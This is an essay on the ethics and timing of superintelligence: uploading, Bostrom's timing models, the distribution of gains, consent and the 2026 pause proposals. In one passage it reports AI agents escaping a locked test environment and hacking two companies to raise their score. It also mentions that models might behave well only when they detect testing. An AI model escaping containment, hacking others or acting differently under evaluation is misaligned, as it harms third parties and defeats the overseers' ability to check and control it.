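Biological theorists think only living tissue can be conscious, so they conclude that a person would not survive the change. Functionalists think the right organization is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He argues that we have no idea how silicon could produce consciousness, but we have no idea how neurons do it either.

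In his main argument, Chalmers imagines a gradual upload in which every new part behaves exactly like the neuron it replaces. The person goes on talking and acting as before, and still reports being conscious. If their consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have taken them from a full inner life to none. If it faded, at some stage they would have lost, say, all experience of sound while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would probably stay throughout.

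A biological theorist can reply that people are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience, as when some patients who go blind after a stroke deny it. But those patients walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's half-replaced person would make no mistakes. The more serious weakness in Chalmers's argument is its assumption that a computer can duplicate everything a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

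A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

### Sudden and gradual replacement

On the pessimistic view, destructive uploading kills the original person. Chalmers imagines a nondestructive scan that leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while the old body lives, it is hard to see how destroying that body could turn him into Dave.

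The optimistic view starts from gradual replacement. Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Dave surely survives the first month, and no later month seems different enough to kill him, so he should survive all 100. The engineers could then do the same work in hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes a few seconds, it seems he should also survive an instant one.

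These arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is wrong. An optimist can say that a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues them, so Dave survives as DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to a different body. A pessimist can say that a person's survival depends on the intermediate stages. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one at a time, whereas a replica built from scratch is a different ship.

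Derek Parfit imagined surgeons putting the two halves of one person's brain into two bodies, with both patients waking up with that person's memories and character. The original person cannot be identical to both, since the patients are now two different people. Yet each has the same connection to the original that an ordinary survivor would have. Parfit concluded that this connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival, and on a view like his, Dave survives the scan twice.

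Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving an upload and is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that destroyed their body and built a duplicate from new matter, while 31% thought the person would die. A careful person should treat an instant upload as an operation with a substantial risk of death, even if the technology works perfectly.

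Whether a person would survive uploading already matters to anyone who signs up for cryonics. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, which most people would count as survival. Loading a scan of the same brain into a computer raises the usual doubts about whether the result is the same person. Someone who thinks it is not should therefore leave instructions to revive the brain itself.

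Rejuvenation raises a smaller version of the problem. If doctors regrew the lost neurons of a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease, the patient could think clearly again but might not recover the memories those neurons had held. Someone who believes survival depends on memory and character would say only part of the patient had survived.

### A copy's happiness and a copy's pain

If a copy of me is not me, I don't gain if it is happy for a thousand years or lose if it is tormented for as long. The same view of identity has to apply to both cases, but people can easily apply it to only one, for example by looking forward to digital immortality while telling themselves that a tormented copy would be somebody else.

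| The upload is | Its happiness or suffering, for the original person | Its happiness or suffering, impartially |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, and the same person | Counts | Counts |
| Conscious, but someone else | Does not count | Counts |
| Not conscious | There is none | There is none |

Someone who is unsure whether a copy would be them can weight the copy's outcomes by the probability that it would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nondestructive scan gives Dave's copy a 95% chance of 1,000 good years and a 5% chance of 1,000 years at a quality weight of −10. The copy's life is then worth 950 − 500 = 450 good years. If Dave thinks there is a 50% chance that the copy would be him, the scan is worth 225 good years to him. If the bad years had a weight of −30, the copy's life would be worth −550 and the scan −275. Dave's doubt halves the expected gain or loss but does not change whether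 the scan is good or bad for him on balance.

A destructive scan is different because Dave gives up the rest of his ordinary life. If he has 40 good years left and the copy is certain to have 1,000, the scan is worthwhile for him only if there is more than a 4% chance that the copy would be him.

On the Parfitian view, a person also has more future selves to worry about. If someone makes 100 copies of Dave, and each has an independent 1% chance of ending up under the control of someone cruel, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Dave would then have a selfish reason to limit the number of copies, even though most of them would probably be happy. An impartial judge would care about all 100, whether or not any of them was Dave.

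### Ten years left or sixty

Even people who are certain to remain themselves can face different gambles. The formula for the best waiting time uses the average person's risk of death, but anyone can substitute their own. The new calculations below keep the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and change only m₀, the yearly risk of death while waiting.

For someone with 60 years left, m₀ is 1/60, or 0.0167. The expression in brackets is 0.2 × (0.0167 + 0.1054) / (0.0167 − 0.0007) = 1.53. Its logarithm is 0.425, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of four years. For someone with 10 years left, the expression is only 0.41, so the best wait is zero.

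| Years left without a launch | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 20% |
| 30 | None | 20% |
| 40 | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50 | 2.5 years | 15.4% |
| 60 | 4 years | 13.1% |

Anyone with less than about 37 years left should want an immediate launch. They also have much more at stake in the timing than people with longer to live. Waiting four years cuts life expectancy from 1,120 years to 816 for someone with 10 years left, but raises it from 1,120 to only 1,142 for someone with 60 years left.

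The table understates how long young people should want to wait, because the formula spreads the risk of death evenly over a lifetime. A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left is very unlikely to die in the next two decades. If their yearly risk is 0.2% while they wait, which allows for some rise with age, the formula gives a wait of about 27 years and a life expectancy of 1,337 years. With the same wait, the person with 10 years left would have a life expectancy of only about 105 years. So the two have strong selfish reasons to want different waits.

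*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and sick may not live to see a later launch, and those whose lives are bad now lose less if an early one kills them. The second effect can be calculated for someone who has 40 years left, discounts the future at 3% a year, and would have a quality weight of 1 after a successful launch. They should accept a risk of death of up to about 50% if their quality weight today is 0.9, and up to about 83% if it is 0.3.

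People's stated preferences may not follow this pattern. Bostrom notes that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for her grandmother's. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

He also worries that people could keep postponing a launch. If those in charge are always neither very old nor very ill, each new group may have its own reasons to wait. As long as safety improves, though, the model recommends a shorter wait each year, even if the average person always has 40 years left. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and five years later it is 4.4. A reader had objected that the recommended delay would stay the same, so the launch would never come. His worry is justified, however, if those in charge are always as healthy as 20-year-olds. On Bostrom's assumptions,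 superintelligence would not lengthen their lives, so only a better quality of life could give them a selfish reason to launch.

### Priority to the worst off

Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that it favours a shorter wait, because the worst off have more to gain from a launch and less to lose, and many of them cannot wait for better odds.

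For example, suppose ten people each have 60 years left and one person has 10. By the same formulas, launching in 1.1 years gives the group the most years in total, although ten of the eleven would choose to wait four years. If the eleventh person's years count double, the best time to launch is now.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. There is still a gap, though a smaller one, in the average number of years that people have left.

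It is less clear whether an old person counts as badly off for having few years left, or well off for having already had many. Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim to it just for having lived less so far.

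He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people aged about 80 may have the shortest lifespans, because they will miss the medical progress that today's children can expect and have not yet lived as long as a centenarian. This gives the old extra weight and again favours an earlier launch, although high infant mortality complicates the pattern in poor countries. Someone who thinks 70 years make a full life would instead give priority to the young and wait longer to launch.

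This serious argument answers the suspicion that only the rich and reckless could want to hurry, but it assumes that the old, the sick and the poor would receive the treatments. If the cures took 20 years to reach someone with a life expectancy of 10 years, that person would have only about a 14% chance of living to receive them.

### How an average gain can hide losses for most people

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* focuses on when to launch superintelligence and leaves most questions about who would benefit for other work. It does mention that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others.

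A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why the models give everyone a longer life, when elites might keep the treatments for themselves, governments might exclude other countries, or the treatments might spread slowly. The reader pointed out that average life expectancy would rise even if only the world's 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Averaged over 8 billion people, the increase would be about four and a half hours.

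That increase is too small to justify any serious risk, but it would not take many beneficiaries to change the result. Suppose that a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that if it succeeds, 5% of people get 1,400 years and the rest keep their 40. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 0.8 × (0.05 × 1,400 + 0.95 × 40) = 86.4. Yet 95% of people see theirs fall from 40 years to 32, because they bear the risk and gain nothing. With the same risk, the average rises if at least 0.74% of people receive the long lives.

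Someone who did not know their own position and considered only expected value would accept this gamble, but someone who knew they were poor would refuse it. People should therefore ask how likely they are to be among those whom doctors treat before they apply Bostrom's limits to themselves.

There are reasons to hope that nearly everyone would receive life-extending treatment. New treatments often start out expensive and become cheap, and a superintelligence could speed this up. Governments would also save a great deal on pensions and care if old people became young again. For long life to remain permanently limited to a few, somebody would have to keep withholding a treatment that cost little to provide. A delay of a decade or two is easier to imagine, and it would most harm the people with the strongest case for hurrying.

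### Wages and ownership

Most people pay for what they need by working, so their share of the gains also depends on wages. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, divide the economy's inputs into human thinking, AI software and physical capital, which includes robots and computer chips. Human work becomes the scarce input and keeps a lasting share of income if people remain necessary for some essential tasks, but that share tends towards zero if AI can do all of them.

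The share that goes to AI software also eventually tends towards zero, because software can spread to whatever hardware is available. Hardware then limits growth, and its owners receive nearly all the income. Ownership is much more concentrated than the ability to work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

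In the past, the growth of capital also helped workers. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep increasing unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this was probably wrong about the past, because when there are too few workers to use all the hammers, hammers lose value and labor becomes more valuable. They think it is probably right about the future, because robots could use the hammers.

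For example, in a hypothetical economy of 100 people, everyone works for the same wage, and ten people also own all the capital. At first, total income is 100, and wages make up 60% of it. Then AI raises total income to 1,000, and wages fall to 3% of the total.

| Income per person | Before | After | After, with a shared 20% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Each of the 90 without capital | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
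| Each of the 10 owners | 4.6 | 97.3 | 79.8 |

Average income rises tenfold, but nine out of ten people become half as rich. A tax of only about 3% on the owners' capital income would restore everyone else to where they started, and a 20% tax would make them almost four times as rich as before. The main danger to ordinary people in a very rich economy is therefore that nobody with power chooses to share the wealth.

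Economists disagree about whether wages would fall like this. In a model in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages rise while AI makes workers more productive, then stagnate or collapse as companies replace them. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), workers keep a fixed share of income for ever if production needs both thinking and physical work, and machines can never do some essential part of the physical work. That share, β, equals the weight of physical work in production. With β at 30%, each worker in the invented economy would earn 3 instead of 0.3. The proof is sound on its assumptions, but a superintelligence that could design good robots would make the most important one false.

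Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. He points out that such scenarios depend on many things at once, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, and who ultimately bears a tax. These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts, but a person with no savings would still be badly exposed if the pessimists turned out to be right.

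Owning shares might not reliably protect people either. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi notes that the prediction that investors will end up owning galaxies assumes that humans will stay in control of their investments even though machines outthink them, and that everyone will keep respecting property claims of unlimited size. Growiec and colleagues describe one future in which AI systems own a growing part of the economy, and another in which they ignore human property rights and could set human incomes at zero. In the second, today's shareholders would be no better off than anyone else.

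### Power after work

Rulers need workers, who can strike, and taxpayers, who can demand something for their money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points to *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose title adapts the idea of a "resource curse". Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, because they do not depend on citizens' work or taxes. A government that lived on the output of AI could do the same, even if nobody in it wished to dominate anyone.

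Taxes would become harder to collect just as people came to depend on them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain that the traditional tax base shrinks as labour's share of income falls. They distinguish the normal return that persuades people to invest from rents, the extra profits above it. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but governments could take a large part of AI companies' rents without slowing growth.

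The form of redistribution also matters. A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, while universal basic capital gives everyone a share of capital. Growiec and colleagues note that taxing capital to pay for a basic income leaves the same few people owning the capital, who would then have an incentive to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Shares in capital grow with the economy automatically, provided people cannot sell them or accumulate other people's. For someone who doubts they will have much political influence later, a share they already own is worth more than a promise of future payments.

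People in countries without leading AI companies have an extra problem, because their governments may have little to tax. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that AI already relies on insecure data work concentrated in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a country's inhabitants fare the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to machines that have taken over part of the economy. A citizen of such a country could therefore lose out even if superintelligence always obeyed its owners.

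A poor person might still gain. If medical treatment became nearly free, a few centuries of health on a small income would be much better than 40 ordinary years, and relative poverty would matter mainly for things that stay scarce, such as land and political influence. Unequal wealth would make the gamble a bad one for most people only if it also kept them from getting treatment or left them without enough to live on.

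### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. In a footnote, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the risk could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would then pass the test if the survivors each lived another 1,400 years, because the average remaining life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than at present.

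The reader who compared this deal with a 97% chance of extinction thought the footnote undermined much of the paper. They also tried to remove every feature that might explain our horror at the deal. A lottery could give everyone the same chance of surviving, and it could choose whole groups of family and friends so that fewer people lost those they loved. The survivors could also enjoy every other benefit of superintelligence. Even with these changes, the deal would kill 97% of people for the sake of 3%.

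Bostrom answered that killing people differs from letting technology progress, and that the results would be radically unequal even if a lottery chose the survivors. The distinction between killing and letting happen is weaker here than in most cases, because somebody has to build the system and switch it on. An engineer who opened a dam knowing that the flood would probably drown the whole valley could not claim merely to have let the water flow. Inequality is a real difference between the deals, but it is an odd reason to prefer a 97% chance that everyone dies, because nobody benefits from there being no better-off survivors.

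The reader added that the objection also applies to the later models, with less extreme numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under Bostrom's timing formula the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to 32%, which gives a life expectancy of 774 years. For a self-interested person, that is the same as a lottery that is certain to kill 32% of people. Many who accept the first description would reject the second, and they need to explain why.

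The comparison with a lottery holds only if everyone faces the same risk. If the builders of a superintelligence had shelters, or if the system was more likely to spare its owners, their own risk might be 5% while everyone else's was 40%. They could then launch years before it was in most people's interest, and the difference would not be visible in the average risk.

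## Consent, public opinion and the dispute over pausing AI

A handful of company leaders and officials will probably decide when to launch a superintelligence, although the launch would put everyone at risk. In 2026 the speed of AI development became the subject of a public dispute. Both sides say they want to save lives, but they sometimes mean different people's lives.

### Whose lives are at stake

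The case against delay rests mostly on the interests of people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom responds to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by writing that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A commenter on his paper wrote that a pause would probably do "grave harm to billions of currently living people", including other readers and their parents.

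Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also has a personal reason to want fast progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Yet he argues for slowing down, because building AI too fast could mean losing control of it.

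Opponents of haste also focus mostly on people alive today. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) calls the appeal to distant generations "an impractical detour", since AI might kill "you and me and all our loved ones" by 2030. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström also cites his own interest, saying that he is 58 and worries about his chances of reaching 65. He cares about future generations too, but does not think his argument depends on them.

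These writers disagree mainly about how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it, rather than about whether to judge selfishly or impartially. Nearly all of them count the interests of people now alive. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a long wait, but someone who expects AI to kill them by 2030 already has a selfish reason to want one.

### Häggström's demand for consent

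Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a powerful new model, although the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people at risk. In Altman's case the possible benefits and harms are both much greater, and nobody knows the odds.

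In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse treatment. If everyone on Earth had the same right over AI, a single refusal would stop it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström concluded in 2025 that the medical idea fits badly with projects that affect whole societies. He asked instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2026 he set the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population" and called Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist.

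Majority consent would be very hard to arrange, since a majority of humanity is more than four billion people, many of whom have never voted in a free election. It also would not guarantee a good decision. As an invented example, suppose a launch would add five years to the life expectancy of 60% of people and take 30 years from the other 40%. If everyone voted selfishly, the launch would win, although average life expectancy would fall by nine years. Future generations would have no vote. Majority consent is better understood as a minimum condition for a fair decision than as a test of whether the gamble is good.

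Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that we put other people's lives at risk every day, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu, so the fact that AI might kill people does not by itself settle the matter. Häggström agrees that tiny risks are acceptable. He would not object to the taxi driver's manoeuvre if it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, far below the risk of crossing a street. They disagree about how large a risk must be before imposing it on others requires their permission.

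The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2%, because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure, but thinks the current risk is in double digits and far too high. He also warns against applying the 2% separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

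Voters could not give informed consent without knowing the risk, and Häggström doubts that today's safety tests can measure it. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. He therefore wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release any model. This demand is reasonable, but it would amount to a permanent ban if developers could never meet it.

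People who would die waiting for a cure have not consented to a ban either. Ordinary morality treats a launch and a ban differently, since a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to leave the patient alone. An AI launch would also involve people who are content with their ordinary lives, and they have a strong claim to be left out of it.

### Who decides, and who does the sums

Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that Bostrom's surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes and leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final choice but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. Likewise, people can work out the consequences of launching AI without first agreeing on who should decide. He added that the real decision will probably come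 from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the most important question may be which way people should nudge them.

Bostrom is right that calculating the odds of an operation is different from authorizing it. But a patient may refuse surgery even when the odds favour it, and his models don't account for such a refusal. Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration despite its disclaimers, which Bostrom called plausible. Häggström is angrier about this, and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone the one that counts future people.

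### What AI company leaders stand to gain

The people who run AI companies would die in a global catastrophe along with everyone else, and Häggström thinks they know this. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. But they also have something to gain that most people do not. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want AGI sooner. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does.

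An example with invented numbers shows how such a prize can change a leader's decision. Two companies are racing. Everyone's chance of survival is 95% if both take their time, 88% if only one rushes, and 85% if both do. Each leader values being first as much as 20 extra percentage points of survival. If only one company rushes, it wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning.

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
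|---|---|---|
| Leader's score for waiting | 95 + 10 = 105 | 88 + 0 = 88 |
| Leader's score for rushing | 88 + 20 = 108 | 85 + 10 = 95 |

Each leader does better by rushing, whatever the other does. But if both rush, each scores 95, instead of the 105 they would get if neither rushed. Everyone else has no prize to win, and their chance of survival falls from 95% to 85%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

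Leaders may also have better motives for rushing. Häggström lists the beliefs that somebody else will build the technology anyway and that humanity will be safer if one's own company builds it first. By his account, the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. A leader who sincerely holds these beliefs will rush just as hard as one who wants glory. Bostrom argues that people who are rich and healthy have less reason to hurry than people who are poor or ill, so comfortable leaders should be less inclined to rush.

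In September 2026, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported Amodei's call to slow down. President Trump was suspicious and, according to WLRN, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering, while others thought it did not go nearly far enough.

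The example suggests a simpler explanation. Both leaders would gain from a rule that made them wait, so even a selfish leader could sincerely want one. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they are unselfish, but no reason to reject the rule. Amodei's account of what his company has done on its own is stronger evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

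### What people say they want

Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites, among other sources, a 2025 *Time* article by Billy Perrigo about a YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults, 60% of whom favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Later that year the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

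Campaigners for stricter rules paid for both surveys, so the wording calls for some caution. But the majorities are large, and other evidence also suggests public support for stricter rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 65% of Americans, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said their government had done too little to regulate AI. Those people could still disagree about superintelligence, since someone may want rules against AI fraud and also hope that AI cures their cancer soon.

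It is less clear how much people want a much longer life. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120. Of these, 56% said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought most other people would want them. The survey is old, and some respondents may have imagined extra decades of frailty. Still, it supports Häggström's suspicion that many people would not take a large risk to live much longer.

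Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how bad people think extinction would be in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. A person who cares mainly about future generations should say the difference between the second and third is greater.

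In one experiment, only about 23% of people found extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to about 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about 77% when humanity would otherwise have gone on to a utopia. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited the study, along with falling birth rates, as evidence that most people do not put the distant future first. That seems right about people's first reactions, but a short reminder of the long-term consequences more than doubled the share, so their considered view may be different.

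Schubert and his colleagues asked for moral judgements, so their results are little help in understanding self-interest. Answers to the other surveys depend on both people's interests and their beliefs about the facts. Two people of the same age and health could give opposite answers because one thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks the chance is 50%.

None of these questions measured how large a risk of death people would accept in return for centuries of healthy life. To find out, researchers would have to state the risk, the number of extra years and the deaths that a delay would cause, and let people change their answers after hearing both sides. Almost anyone would prefer proven safety if it involved no delay, so the number relevant to Bostrom's argument is how many would still wait if they might die before the launch.

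### How a pause could backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If experts call for a pause but nobody listens, and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning.

A pause could also stop the wrong work. Badly designed rules might produce paperwork and "safety theater" without making AI safer. Developers might carry on in secret or move to less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, development could shift from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power.

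During a pause, researchers might go on improving chips and algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could jump straight to a far more powerful system, and society would have had no chance to get used to the ones in between. In an extreme case, dangerous AI might eventually run on home computers, where nobody could control it. The world would also spend longer exposed to dangers from existing AI that a more advanced system might have reduced.

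The remaining dangers of a pause are political. A pause might cause a recession, and a poorer world might be more violent. Campaigners might become extremists, and companies might become defensive and push out their own safety researchers. Countries might cheat on a treaty or accuse each other of cheating. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful surveillance system that a dictator could later use. A temporary pause might never end, because those in charge could keep finding reasons to delay the launch.

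Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, so the length of the list is little evidence on whether a pause would do more harm than good. Racing to build AI also carries several of them, including secret military projects, rivalry between countries and the use of AI to seize power. He acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by bringing more money into safety research. The list is most useful for comparing different kinds of pause.

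Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new authority but could currently last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but has a greater risk of bureaucracy and militarization. A worldwide prohibition with good inspections would leave fewer places to cheat but would be the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom also suggests a limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

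### The 2026 proposals to slow or ban AI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score. According to Axios, Altman later said the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). According to The Decoder's *Frontier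 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories want the ability to slow down but are not asking anyone to stop, and they disagree among themselves.

Bostrom's late pause would need such tools to outlast one company's lead. Most of the dangers he lists do not yet apply to the employees' request, because the request would not pause anything by itself.

Anthropic's position shifted during 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted a worldwide agreement to pause AI development temporarily or at least slow it down. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He proposed a law requiring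 risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, as well as limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes one such limit, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor. Like Bostrom, Amodei thinks a delay is most useful once researchers have a capable system to study. He compares pausing in 2023 to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Bostrom would hurry to AGI and then pause, whereas Amodei wants to slow down on the way there. If developers waited 90 days before each new generation, four to eight waits would provide the extra "year or two" for safety work that Amodei asked for in September.

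A new calculation uses Bostrom's illustrative rates of safety progress to estimate how much a short pause might reduce risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 70% a year, the rate he assumes just after AGI arrives, it drops to about 16% after 60 days and 15% after 90. At 10% a year, it is still 19.5% after 90 days.

About 15 million people, or 0.2% of humanity, die every 90 days. Even at the slower rate of safety progress, a 90-day wait would reduce the risk to the average living person by more than that, so it passes a test that gives no weight to future generations. Someone with ten years left has roughly a 2.4% chance of dying during the wait. They should support it if safety improves quickly but oppose it if safety improves slowly.

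The proposal pleased few people outside the company. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it met with "a chilly reception", and the safety experts quoted by Common Dreams thought it would not prevent the most dangerous advances. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws had already asked for more in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September. They wanted the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for slowing down, and to keep cooperating until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability.

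Others want a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligence permanently. According to WLRN, their definition covers both systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans. Read literally, this would also forbid AGI, which would rule out the late pause that Bostrom recommends. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but Sanders and Casar do not plan for that. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

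The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the letter by the time the newsletter was published.

| Proposal | How long development would wait | Whose interests the authors name |
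|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's late pause | Usually months or a few years | People now alive |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No delay yet, only the means to impose one | Society at large |
| Amodei's outline | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each powerful model | Humanity, mainly through better health and less poverty |
| 2025 open letter | Until scientists agree and the public strongly supports it | None in the demand itself |
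| Sanders and Casar's bill | Permanently | Humans whom AI could dominate |

Only Bostrom says clearly whether he is counting future generations. The others can attract supporters who would disagree about that. This ambiguity is useful for a campaign, but it leaves open how long a delay should last once the risk has fallen to a few percent. Many people now alive would then gain from a launch, but someone speaking for later generations could still want to wait for decades.

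The 2025 letter comes closest to meeting Häggström's demand, because it makes public support a condition for going ahead. Amodei agrees that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and his proposed law would let the government block an unsafe model. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely, but the company would make that judgement itself. If the public thought the technology was safe enough but still did not want it, they would have to persuade their government to pass a different law.
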